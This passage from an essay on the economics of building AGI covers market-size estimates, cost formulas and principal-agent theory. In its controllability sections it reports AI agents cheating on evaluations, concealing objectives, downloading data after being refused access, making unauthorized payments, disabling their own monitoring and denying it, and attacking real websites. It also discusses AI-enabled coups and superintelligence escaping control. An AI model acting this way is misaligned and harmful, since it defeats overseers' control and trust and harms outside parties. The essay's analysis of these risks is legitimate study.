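*SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM*, by Cape Fear Advisors, traces the $22.7 trillion to an estimate of the world's digital economy rather than a sum of wages. The S-1 lists among its sources a report by the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body, which puts the digital economy at about $22.7 trillion. That includes any economic activity that digital technology enables or significantly enhances, such as online shopping, card payments, telecommunications and Netflix. SpaceX doesn't explain its calculation, but it is hard to believe the figures match by chance.

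The digital economy is a poor measure of what businesses might pay for AI. A shop that sells $100 of shoes online won't spend $100 on software to sell them. Industry forecasts for all business software in 2030 range from $1.1 trillion to $1.4 trillion, so SpaceX's figure is 16 to 20 times too large by the usual definition. Cape Fear Advisors also finds that SpaceX has almost no revenue from such applications today.

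Some of SpaceX's smaller estimates are nearly as bold. The company would earn roughly $760 billion a year from subscriptions if everyone aged ten or over outside China and Russia paid nearly $12 a month. Its estimate for AI infrastructure appears to assume that renting a chip will still cost $3.33 an hour, as it did in 2025. The price had already fallen from about $8 in early 2023, and if it fell to $1.75 by 2030, the estimate would drop by about half.

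Ryan Cummings, an economist at Stanford, told Axios that SpaceX's estimate of its total market was "farcical". Axios' *SpaceX's galaxy math* notes that the estimate equals about a quarter of everything the world produces. Before selling shares in 2019, Uber similarly put its market at $5.7 trillion by counting essentially every journey in 175 countries. Amazon described only the $90 billion market for books in 1997, so a modest estimate doesn't show that a company lacks ambition. SpaceX's filing warns that its estimates "may prove to be inaccurate".

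SpaceX's purchase of xAI is better evidence that SpaceX takes AI seriously. Reuters reports that the AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and accounted for $12.7 billion of the combined companies' $20.7 billion in capital spending. But Musk founded xAI and controls SpaceX, so he may have had other reasons for combining them, such as to fund xAI's losses.

Even a market estimate based on wages would overstate what developers can earn. In the $400 job, the employer needs two attempts on average, so the developer gets $10, the checkers get $80 and the employer saves $310. A developer without competitors could charge up to $160 an attempt, or $320 a job, before the employer went back to hiring a person. The developer could therefore earn anywhere from 2.5% to 80% of the original wage, depending mainly on how much competition it has.

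Still, 2.5% of the world's $60 trillion in wages is $1.5 trillion, more than twenty times Anthropic's annual revenue at its recent pace. Brunicki expects professional investors to treat the $30 trillion more or less as a mission statement and look at nearer goals, such as Anthropic's reported aim of almost $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade, which is less than 1% of $30 trillion. Even if a market estimate is absurd as a forecast, a tiny part of it would be enough to make V enormous.

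### Why one model for everything

A single general AI might replace many kinds of workers for less money than a separate program for each occupation. If there were 1,000 occupations and each program cost $100 million to develop, the programs would cost $100 billion altogether. A general model that cost $50 billion would then save a developer money, even if it did no job better than the specialized program would. The general model could also do work that is too rare or too varied for anyone to write a program for it.

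The economist Henry Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, adds that generality saves customers from having to explain how to do a job. It would take far too much work to list every situation that might arise and say what to do in each. A lawyer whose car is making an odd noise just asks a mechanic to fix it, because diagnosing the fault and then giving exact instructions would take longer. Likewise, an employer could give a general AI a goal and let it find the method. Thompson concludes that the more tasks people can delegate to such a system, the stronger their incentive to create it.

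Brunicki warns that Anthropic could lose much of its market to industry-specific models built on cheaper open-source systems. Those models usually still start from a general model that someone else paid to train, so the developer who pays for generality may not be the one who profits from it.

### When part of the job stays human

Work that AI can't do limits how much an employer gains from the rest. Sotala uses Amdahl's law, a rule about computer programs, to show why more processors may not make a digital mind much faster. The same rule works for jobs. If AI does a fraction f of a job n times as fast as a person, and the person still does the remainder, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

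**1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)**

Even if AI does 90% of a job instantly, the remaining 10% takes as long as before, so the whole job gets done only ten times as fast. The person doing that 10% may also become more valuable, because the speed of the whole job now depends only on how fast they work.

David Autor and Neil Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that AI will change the value of expertise and won't simply eliminate jobs. Their earlier paper *Expertise* (2025) studied four decades of automation in the United States. Where machines took over the less expert parts of an occupation, wages rose and employment fell, because the remaining work was harder and fewer people could do it. Where machines took over the expert parts, wages fell and employment rose. Satellite navigation had a similar effect on taxi driving by letting people who had never learned the streets do the job. In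 both cases, employers may save much less than the share of work automated suggests.

The tasks left to people limit how much AI can speed up a job, which gives developers a reason to build more than a good assistant. Raising AI's share of a job from 90% to 99% lifts the greatest possible speed-up from ten times to a hundred, and at 100% nobody has to wait for a person. Automating the last few tasks is therefore worth more than automating the earlier ones, and only something like AGI could do them in every office job. This is the best economic argument for AGI over narrower tools, but it doesn't apply to physical work or to jobs where the law requires a licensed person or customers insist on dealing with a person.

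### Competition and falling prices

If several developers can replace the same workers, they will undercut one another, and most of the savings will go to their customers. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on one test of PhD-level science fell even faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

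At that rate, a developer that doesn't improve its model must sell 13 times as much work each year to keep its revenue level. Sotala describes the same process from the worker's side. Drawing on the economist Robin Hanson, he explains that owners could keep copying digital workers until each one earned only enough to pay for its hardware. This would ruin human competitors, but it would also leave very little profit for the company that owned the copies.

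The cost formula suggests that developers can escape this by building more reliable models. Suppose last year's model is now free and succeeds half the time. If each check costs $40, a completed job costs $80 on average. The developer of a new model that succeeds 90% of the time could charge up to $32 an attempt before customers preferred the free one. As long as checking is expensive, customers will pay for better models even when adequate ones cost almost nothing. But that advantage lasts only until a rival offers an equally reliable model for less. Competition therefore reduces the profit from any one model and pushes developers to keep building better ones.

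### Profitable for whom?

In a 2022 essay, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued that businesses, researchers and governments put too much effort into machines that imitate people and too little into machines that help people do new things. He imagined ancient Greeks automating all the work of their time, such as weaving tunics and making pottery. They would have had plenty of leisure, but their standard of living would have been far below ours, because most of the improvement since then has come from things they didn't have. In what he called the "Turing Trap", workers whom machines can replace lose the bargaining power they would need to demand a different kind of technology.

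Replacing a worker with AI can profit the employer even when it makes people worse off overall. Suppose a worker is paid $400 for a job that AI can do for $390, including the cost of checking, and the worker's next-best job pays $300. The employer gains $10 and the worker loses $100, a combined loss of $90. If AI does the job for $90 instead, the employer gains $310, more than enough to compensate the worker, though it has no obligation to do so. Taxes can make replacements that cause a combined loss more common, because many governments tax wages more heavily than equipment. Replaced workers also have less to spend, but each employer loses so few of its own customers this way that it has little reason to take this into account.

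Barnett and colleagues reply that full automation would create vast abundance, including goods nobody can imagine today and cures that could greatly extend people's lives. This is a good answer to the example of the Greeks, because an AGI would by definition be able to replace inventors as well as weavers, so imitating people would produce new things. It is a much weaker answer to the problem of bargaining power, since abundance doesn't ensure that people without wages get a share.

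They also consider the replacement of workers inevitable. Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, disputes this in a reply published by the Cosmos Institute, arguing that people can choose which technologies to develop first. Both sides run AI companies and benefit if investors and recruits accept their view. Brynjolfsson's objection changes little about a developer's own decision unless the developer cares about the workers or expects governments to step in. In the rule for deciding to build, the workers' losses reduce V only through a, the weight the developer gives to other people.

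### How much work AI has replaced

Some of the clearest evidence of AI doing paid work comes from Anthropic, which sells the AI model Claude. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Engineers now spend more time directing and reviewing Claude's work than writing code line by line.

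Writing code was only part of the engineers' job, and they still do the rest, including much of the checking, so this is not the same as replacing 90% of them. The extra code also isn't worth 45 times as much just because there is 45 times as much of it, since software can be longer than necessary and people may ask for programs they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand.

Research is closer to what Anthropic ultimately sells. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The exact percentage is not very reliable, because Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind it, but the size of the increase is harder to dismiss.

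A developer may gain more from replacing its own researchers than from replacing a customer's staff, because doing so could speed up the development of every later model. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 as a plan to "close the loop" by having AI improve AI, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. If he is right, part of the economic case for AGI doesn't depend on outside employers.

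Studies published in 2026 disagree about whether AI is eliminating jobs in the wider economy. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that US employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount.

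Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible. Interest rates are one possible cause, because central banks in all three places were raising them in late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

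The studies are more consistent than they seem. The American one measures how many young people have jobs and the French one how many get permanent contracts, and neither found a broad loss of work. Both are compatible with employers using AI for tasks they used to give beginners while keeping experienced staff to check the results. This is what the cost formula would predict, since AI makes attempts cheap but checking them still takes someone who knows the work. The Canadian result is a reason to doubt that AI caused most of the fall in hiring, and separating the effect of AI from that of a weak job market will take more than a few years of data.

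## The claim that AI is easier to direct than people

Besides paying workers for their time, employers pay managers to supervise the work. Employers also have to negotiate wages, and they lose money when a worker does something other than what they wanted. Economists call the underlying difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as an employer, relies on an agent, such as an employee, who has their own aims and usually knows things the principal doesn't. For example, a sales manager can see yesterday's orders but not how hard the salesperson tried on the calls.

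In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Jensen and Meckling split the cost of delegating work to an agent into what the principal spends on monitoring and incentives, what the agent spends on reassuring the principal, and the loss that remains because the agent still makes some decisions the principal wouldn't. Part of a worker's wage can also be a cost of control. In *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (1984), Shapiro and Stiglitz argued that employers who can't watch everyone pay above the going rate so that workers have something to lose if a manager catches them shirking.

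People can also bargain, strike, refuse an instruction, or leave for a competitor with what they have learned. Some of this protects the employer. For example, a nurse who disobeys a doctor by refusing to give a dose that looks ten times too high may save the hospital from a lawsuit.

### What AI is supposed to offer

AI might avoid many of these costs, though each advantage has a complication:

| With people | With AI | Complication |
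|---|---|---|
| They ask for raises and can strike | A model makes no wage claims | Its developer can raise the price or withdraw the model |
| Managers see only part of the work | Software can record every action | Someone has to check the records in time |
| Everyone works differently | Copies behave in much the same way | Copies share the same faults |
| They remember grievances and keep bad habits | The user can start again with a fresh copy | The fresh copy also lacks anything useful the old one learned |
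| Training takes years and may not work | The developer can retrain the model | Retraining can add new faults, and few customers can do it themselves |

Elijah Clark, a chief executive who advises other chief executives on AI, has made this claim: "AI doesn't go on strike. It doesn't ask for a pay raise" (Landymore, *CEO Brags That He Gets "Extremely Excited" Firing People*).

Artisan, a start-up that sells an AI sales assistant, spent $2 million on billboards in San Francisco and New York with the slogan "Stop hiring humans". It also advertised that its AI workers "won't complain about work-life balance" (UKTN, 2025). Its chief executive, Jaspar Carmichael-Jack, told UKTN that start-ups find it hard to get attention. In *Why we put "stop hiring humans" on billboards* (Carmichael-Jack, 2026), he gives a milder account, writing that he meant tedious work such as mass emailing and that customers'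 sales teams usually grow. Artisan retired the slogan in August 2026 and began recruiting its first human sales representative to make phone calls. Both the slogan and the milder account help sell Artisan's product, so neither is strong evidence of what employers want.

Clark and Carmichael-Jack make money from AI or from advice about it. Two such examples can't show how common the motive is among ordinary employers, and nobody seems to have surveyed employers about it directly. Investors such as Brunicki, who described the market for AI as the labor market, have talked about the size of the opportunity rather than obedience.

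Employers may also prefer not to say that they want control. Andy Challenger, whose firm helps laid-off workers find new jobs, warns in Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026) that a company can damage its reputation if people see it as "working hard to replace employees with software". AI can also make people easier to direct without replacing them. Brady (2026), in *One reason CEOs tie layoffs to AI?*, suggests that linking layoffs to AI motivates the remaining employees to adopt the technology. Workers who think a machine could take their jobs may also ask for smaller raises, even if the machine couldn't do the work.

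### Control or cost: the argument over earlier machines

Economists and historians were debating whether employers adopt machines for control or for savings long before AI products were sold. In *What Do Bosses Do?* (1974), the economist Stephen Marglin studied the period when English merchants delivered wool or cotton to families who worked at home. The families chose their own hours and sometimes kept some of the material. Marglin argued that early factory owners gained mainly by bringing workers under one roof, where the owners could set the hours and watch them work.

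Adam Smith credited the output of a pin factory to dividing the work into many small operations. Marglin replied that one person could get most of the same time savings by doing the first operation on a whole batch of pins, then the second, and so on. But workers who each knew only one operation needed a boss to combine their work.

Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, extended the argument to the twentieth century in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He thought managers systematically separated the planning of work from its execution. Once managers held the knowledge that had belonged to skilled workers, a company could hire cheaper people and replace them easily.

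David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984) tested this idea on machine tools, which cut metal into parts. Industry had two promising ways to automate them after the Second World War. With record-playback, the machine recorded a skilled machinist's movements while they made the first part by hand, then repeated them. With numerical control, programmers in an office wrote the instructions. Industry largely chose numerical control, and Noble thought it appealed to managers partly because it took control away from the shop floor.

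Economists reasonably reply that efficiency can explain the same choices. David Landes argued in *What Do Bosses Really Do?* (1986) that factories succeeded because they produced more cheaply, especially once they had powered machinery. Numerically controlled machines could make complicated aircraft parts that were very hard to cut by hand, and the US Air Force, which wanted such parts, paid for much of the technology's development. Even preventing theft by home workers reduces costs, so an owner who wanted only profit would have done it.

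Control that saves money is already part of profit in the rule for deciding to build. It is a separate motive only when somebody gives up profit to get it. Noble describes a possible case at a General Electric plant in Massachusetts, where managers gave the operators of numerically controlled machines more say over their work and later ended the experiment. He thought the managers ended it because they feared for their authority. In an equivalent case for AI, an employer would choose an AI over a cheaper and equally good person, but neither Clark nor Carmichael-Jack describes one.

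Obedience is also an odd reason to want AGI in particular, because simpler machines such as numerically controlled lathes already follow instructions exactly and can't go on strike. A general AI is attractive because it can find its own method, but as Thompson points out, that ability also lets it choose harmful steps. An employer who relies on one faces the principal-agent problem again, because the AI makes its own decisions and may know more about the work than the employer does.

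### Belrose and Pope's case that AI is easy to control

In *AI is easy to control* (2023), AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that developers have far better tools for shaping an AI than parents, schools or employers have for shaping people. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

Belrose and Pope pointed out that a developer can read and alter every number in a neural network, whereas nobody has such access to a brain. Training adjusts those numbers directly towards the behavior the developer rewards. The two expected training to dismantle any part of the network devoted to a secret murder plot and reuse that part to improve performance. Developers can also control everything an AI sees, test it in simulated situations, erase its memory and run the test again. Belrose and Pope expected this control to extend even to superhuman AI, because each generation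 of controllable AI could help control the next.

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, objected that people can see a network's numbers without understanding what is going on inside it. It might take decades of work to give a satisfying reason why a language model reliably answers "apple" rather than "banana". *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* makes a similar point. Byrnes also thought Pope and Belrose's argument assumed future AI would resemble language models. An AI that keeps learning as it works would change after every experiment, as people do, so repeating a test would be less informative.

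Belrose replied in the comments on Byrnes's post that developers could include this learning in their experiments. They could also interrupt an AI's reasoning, return the AI to an earlier state, or make it explain itself in ordinary language.

Another commenter, Sam Marks, raised what now looks like the most important objection. Developers reward what looks good to the people or programs judging an AI, which may not be what the developers want. A model might then learn to please or deceive its judges. Marks asked, for example, whether a model trained with a "thumbs-up" button would come to value people's happiness or the pressing of the button.

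OpenAI later ran into this problem in practice. According to *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, it trained GPT-4o partly on ratings from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on its website, and the model became so flattering that OpenAI had to withdraw an update. The episode supports Marks on what can go wrong, but it also supports Belrose and Pope on how quickly a developer can undo a change. A company could not easily do the same with a workforce that had become sycophantic.

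Developers have had some success in removing bad behavior. In tests by Anthropic, frontier models took harmful actions in invented scenarios involving blackmail and corporate espionage. The company has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. It has also studied cases in which a model acts on its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or hiding a change to code.

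AI models' explanations of their own behavior have become less dependable. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI found the written reasoning of its Astra model reveals substantially less about possible misbehavior than before. In its S-1, Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this could make it harder to measure how closely the models' aims match the intended ones (Nolan). Belrose and Pope were right that developers can test AI in ways nobody could test an employee, but those tests are less useful if a model behaves differently when it recognizes that it is being tested.

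### What customers can expect from present models

The claim that AI is easy to direct may mean that a customer can direct today's models, that their developer can, or that anyone could direct a superintelligence. Evidence for one meaning may be evidence against another. Belrose and Pope argued that "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules, do not show that AI is hard to control, because the user who writes the prompt is controlling the model. Marks replied that the developer had tried to make the model follow those rules whatever a user wrote, and had failed.

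Today's models are fairly easy to direct on ordinary requests; otherwise, businesses would not be spending so much more on them. Problems are more likely when the work is long, difficult or hard to check. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that do sloppy work and oversell it, although its author often gives them unusually hard tasks, which makes these faults more common and easier to notice. Employers may recognize this problem, since a worker who exaggerates what they have done is a standard example of an agent who knows more than the principal.

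Gray Swan, a security start-up, published cheating rates for AI agents in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). It ran the agents through 25 test scenarios, and the results varied enormously:

| Model | Developer | Test runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

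Two of Google's models differ by almost 55 percentage points, so a customer can't judge a model by who made it. These figures also don't mean that Gemini 3.8 Flash would cheat on most office work, because the 25 scenarios are not a sample of ordinary jobs.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every frontier model it examined tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations, The Decoder reported. AISI counted actions that went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule, and it had not prompted any model to cheat. It used another AI to find the cases and considers its figures lower bounds because that AI may have missed some. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes raised concerns about a prohibited action and then took it anyway, which would be harder to excuse in an employee than misunderstanding the rule.

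OpenAI offers business customers a service that monitors agents and can stop a conversation. *Misalignment monitoring*, published by OpenAI, warns that the service can miss problems and advises customers to keep human approval for consequential actions. Customers who follow this advice still have to pay someone to supervise the agents.

### What developers can and can't control

Developers have more power over a model than any customer does, but they lost control of some of their own agents in 2026. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed 19 such incidents by mid-October. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later.

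In June, one of OpenAI's internal models downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access. Its written reasoning repeatedly included the question of whether this was ethical, but the model went ahead. On June 26, another model made an unauthorized payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that testers hadn't given it. OpenAI found that case in September.

TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by September 26 OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of activity by misaligned agents. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one then denied doing so (ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

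Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, thinks OpenAI may have accidentally trained some of this behavior into its agents. Developers often use a program to grade a model's work during training. If the program misses a successful cheat, it rewards the model, and training makes that kind of cheat more likely. In the hospital case, an automated grader marked some of the model's responses correct and others incorrect, and did not consistently flag what the model had done. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading, extended its monitoring, and cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation.

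Anthropic's incidents began with a setup error in cybersecurity exercises built by an outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the error connected the models to the open internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, while Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library. This looks more like acting on false information than disobeying instructions.

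The mistaken instructions don't fully explain the behavior. When Anthropic edited one transcript to add stronger hints that the exercise was real, Claude Mythos 5 recognized that real harm had become more likely but still attacked. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned but narrow, because the models kept to their exercises, didn't conceal anything and sometimes tried to stop. It thought such behavior unlikely in ordinary use. In October, however, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described actions on other real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, although Anthropic called the impact minimal.

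These cases are a fair test of the advantages in the first table. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for similar incidents, and no employer could review its workers' past actions so thoroughly. But OpenAI's records did not stop the hospital download while it was happening. We also have no comparable rate for people, so nineteen incidents among an enormous number of agent runs could be better than a large human workforce would do, or worse if OpenAI missed many others.

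Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR assessed this claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited abilities rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. That offers little reassurance about the more capable models Anthropic plans to build. METR also called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

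Poor control can keep a developer from releasing a model. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks.

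The company gave up sales of a model it had already paid to train, so this is better evidence than a promise. It doesn't show whether OpenAI acted from concern for the public, since releasing a deceptive model could also lose customers and bring lawsuits. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which then had the lowest cheating rate of the models in the table. This suggests a developer can improve control fairly quickly when it decides to, although outsiders can't easily compare the new model with one that OpenAI never released.

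### What misconduct does to the savings

In the earlier cost comparison, a job that costs $400 with a person costs $90 with AI. Those prices leave out the harm a worker might do. If m is the chance of serious misconduct on each job and D is the damage it causes, then:

**expected cost = price of the finished job + (m × D)**

Suppose m is 1% for AI and 0.2% for people. These rates are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on the damage at stake:

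| Damage per case (D) | AI | Person |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $100 | $402 |
| $10,000 | $190 | $420 |
| $50,000 | $590 | $500 |
| $1 million | $10,090 | $2,400 |

With $50,000 at stake, the AI costs more overall, although its price is less than a quarter of the person's. It starts out $310 cheaper, which is 0.62% of $50,000, so the saving disappears once the AI's misconduct rate is more than 0.62 percentage points above the human rate.

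Gray Swan's rates shouldn't be put straight into this formula, because most cheating on a task does far less than $50,000 of damage and nobody has published the same test for people. If they were, GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% would just pass the formula's test. Jason Droege, who runs the AI company Scale, gives a more ordinary example in Semafor's *Scale’s CEO says AI-related layoffs are often theater*. He considers AI too unreliable for some of the most important decisions, such as financial ones where a mistake could mean $200,000 a year in extra taxes. That would be an error rather than misconduct, but the employer's loss enters the formula in the same way.

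Supervision can make the AI cheaper than the person again. Suppose an expert charges $100 to review each AI job and catches three-quarters of the misconduct in time. At $50,000 of damage, the expected cost is $90 for the job itself, $100 for the review and $125 for the misconduct the expert misses, or $315 in total. The employer then pays more for the review than for the job itself.

Identical copies can also fail together, which concentrates losses. Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI jobs a day. If 1% go wrong independently, at $50,000 each, the company loses an average of $500,000 a day. If all the copies instead share one fault that appears on one day in a hundred, the average is the same, but the company may lose nothing for weeks and then $50 million in a day. Many companies could afford the steady losses but would not survive the sudden one, and insurance may not help. According to Nolan,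 Anthropic has warned investors that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The formula also assumes that the employer pays for the damage. But Claude attacked somebody else's website, and OpenAI's model used somebody else's wallet. An employer or developer that expects outsiders to bear most of the harm will count only part of D, and may go ahead with AI that costs more than it saves overall.

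### Directing a superintelligence

Developers' own statements give the least support to the third claim, that someone could direct a superintelligence. In 2023 OpenAI's Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever wrote that "we don't have a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI". They explained that existing methods rely on people's ability to supervise an AI, and that people won't be able to reliably supervise one much smarter than they are. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* quotes the passage.

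*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which giving an AI a goal can fail. The developer may specify the goal badly, much as a legislature may leave a loophole in a tax law. Or the AI may learn a different goal that produced the right behavior throughout training, and the difference shows only after release. The paper proposes building systems that explain and predict without pursuing goals. Such a system might help find a cure for a disease, but it would be a poor replacement for an employee, so developers who want to automate jobs have less reason to build it.

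Belrose and Pope answered that each generation of AI could help control the next. In the comments on Byrnes's post, Greenblatt accepted this if each generation can make sure that its successor truly has the right aims. The approach may fail if developers can only rely on safeguards to get useful work out of an AI they can't trust, because the AI might cooperate until it received a task too difficult for people to check. Mikhail Samin (2023), in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, likewise thought that success with weaker systems would not carry over to a superintelligence.

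Experts who disagree about whether AI can be controlled mostly want the same outcome. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyze arguments about AI risk on a popular podcast. Yann LeCun expected developers to handle the dangers through gradual improvement and countermeasures. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Both considered human extinction unacceptable, but they disagreed about how fast AI's abilities would arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

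Thompson considers what might happen if control fails. In his simplest model, a superintelligence wants zinc that people own and can either buy it or steal it. With S for its payoff from successful theft, E for its payoff from trade and P for the punishment, he assumes:

**S > E > −P**

A superintelligence gains most from theft if people do nothing, but it gains more from trade than from theft that people punish. It therefore trades only if it believes people will punish theft. Thompson argues that even a superintelligence too strong to punish might not take everything, because it would want people to keep producing. He expects the worst outcome only if people can't punish the superintelligence, they can't escape to a rival one, and it has no patience for future gains. This is a reason to doubt that catastrophe is certain. But a superintelligence that leaves people enough to live on still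 isn't taking their orders, so the model gives employers no reason to expect an obedient worker.

### Orders that nobody refuses

When workers refuse an order, they can frustrate their employer but protect everybody else. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Refusal doesn't always work. In Beijing two years earlier, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters, but the army found other commanders who would.

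A leader who wants to seize power has always needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this protection. If AI could do these people's work, the leader would need only the people who control the AI. They also worry that someone might secretly build loyalties into a system that everybody else believes is neutral, or that a small group might have exclusive access to the most powerful models.

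In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a slower danger that requires no coup. Governments depend on people to pay taxes, run offices and fight wars, which gives governments a reason to keep them educated, healthy and reasonably content. If AI took over most of that work, this reason would weaken. People might still be able to vote, but they could no longer pressure governments by threatening to stop working.

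Both arguments assume that AI would obey whoever controlled it. The incidents of 2026 make that less certain, but an agent that ignores a website's restrictions does not provide the check that an officer provides by refusing an unlawful order. Developers could train models to refuse such orders, and some already train them to refuse dangerous requests. The developer would then have some control over what its customers can order, which a government may not accept.

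Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is an early example. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, because those purposes could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that in February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and that the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal district court ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, but in September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one.

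According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026), a majority of the judges accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The company risked losing government business by refusing to drop its limits, which is fairly good evidence that it cared about them, though the refusal may also have helped its reputation with other customers and with researchers it wants to hire.

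The Pentagon considered a model less controllable if its developer could restrict it, while Anthropic saw the same restrictions as a way to keep control over what its model did. A government that wins such a dispute gets a system that may carry out orders some soldiers would refuse. If the developer wins, executives of a private company, whom voters can't remove, decide which lawful orders the system will follow.

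## Rivals, and the belief that someone will build it anyway

A developer can believe that society would be safer without AGI and still decide to build it. The developer may reason that somebody will build AGI anyway, and that the world will be better off if the developer gets there first. Sam Altman made this argument to Elon Musk in an email on May 25, 2015, about six months before they and others launched OpenAI. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

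The message appears in *OpenAI email archives*, which a user of the web forum LessWrong compiled from OpenAI's blog and the papers in Musk's later lawsuit against the company. In the email, Altman did not explain why Google would be a bad choice, or consider whether a new competitor would make Google hurry.

### When joining a race makes sense

Suppose a developer thinks a rival's AGI would be worth −100 to the world, while its own would be worth 0. The rival has a 90% chance of building it. If the developer enters the race, it has a 20% chance of building AGI first.

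If the developer stays out, the expected result is 0.9 × −100, or −90. If it enters, the rival can win only in the 80% of cases where the developer doesn't, so the expected result is 0.8 × 0.9 × −100, or −72. Entering is better by 18, even though the developer's own AGI benefits nobody. The rule for deciding to build counts preventing harm as a benefit to others, so those 18 points belong in V. A developer that cares only about itself can make a similar argument, because a rival's AGI could take its customers.

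Now suppose the rival had only a 50% chance of success until the developer's entry made it work harder, which raised the chance to 90%. Staying out would have been worth −50, and entering is still worth −72, so entering is a mistake. If s is the developer's chance of getting there first, q₀ the rival's chance if the developer stays out and q₁ the rival's chance if it enters, then entering makes sense only when

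**(1 − s) × q₁ < q₀**

With s at 0.2 and q₁ at 0.9, the rival must have had more than a 72% chance of succeeding anyway.

The developer's own AGI might also do harm:

| Case | Stay out | Enter |
|---|---|---|
| Rival has a 90% chance either way; our AGI is harmless | −90 | −72 |
| Same, but our AGI is half as harmful as the rival's | −90 | −82 |
| Same, but our AGI is just as harmful | −90 | −92 |
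| Our entry raises the rival's chance from 50% to 90%; our AGI is harmless | −50 | −72 |

In the second case, the developer expects its own AGI to be a disaster and still has a reason to build it. If a rival is almost certain to succeed, the developer only has to think itself slightly more trustworthy than the rival to justify going ahead, and most founders probably do. If two developers think this about each other, both start building, and each takes the other's work as evidence that somebody was going to build AGI anyway.

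The third case matters most to people who fear losing control of AGI. If an AI escapes its builder's control, the builder's good intentions don't help much. A developer with this fear needs to be better than its rivals at keeping AGI under control, which is harder to establish than kinder aims.

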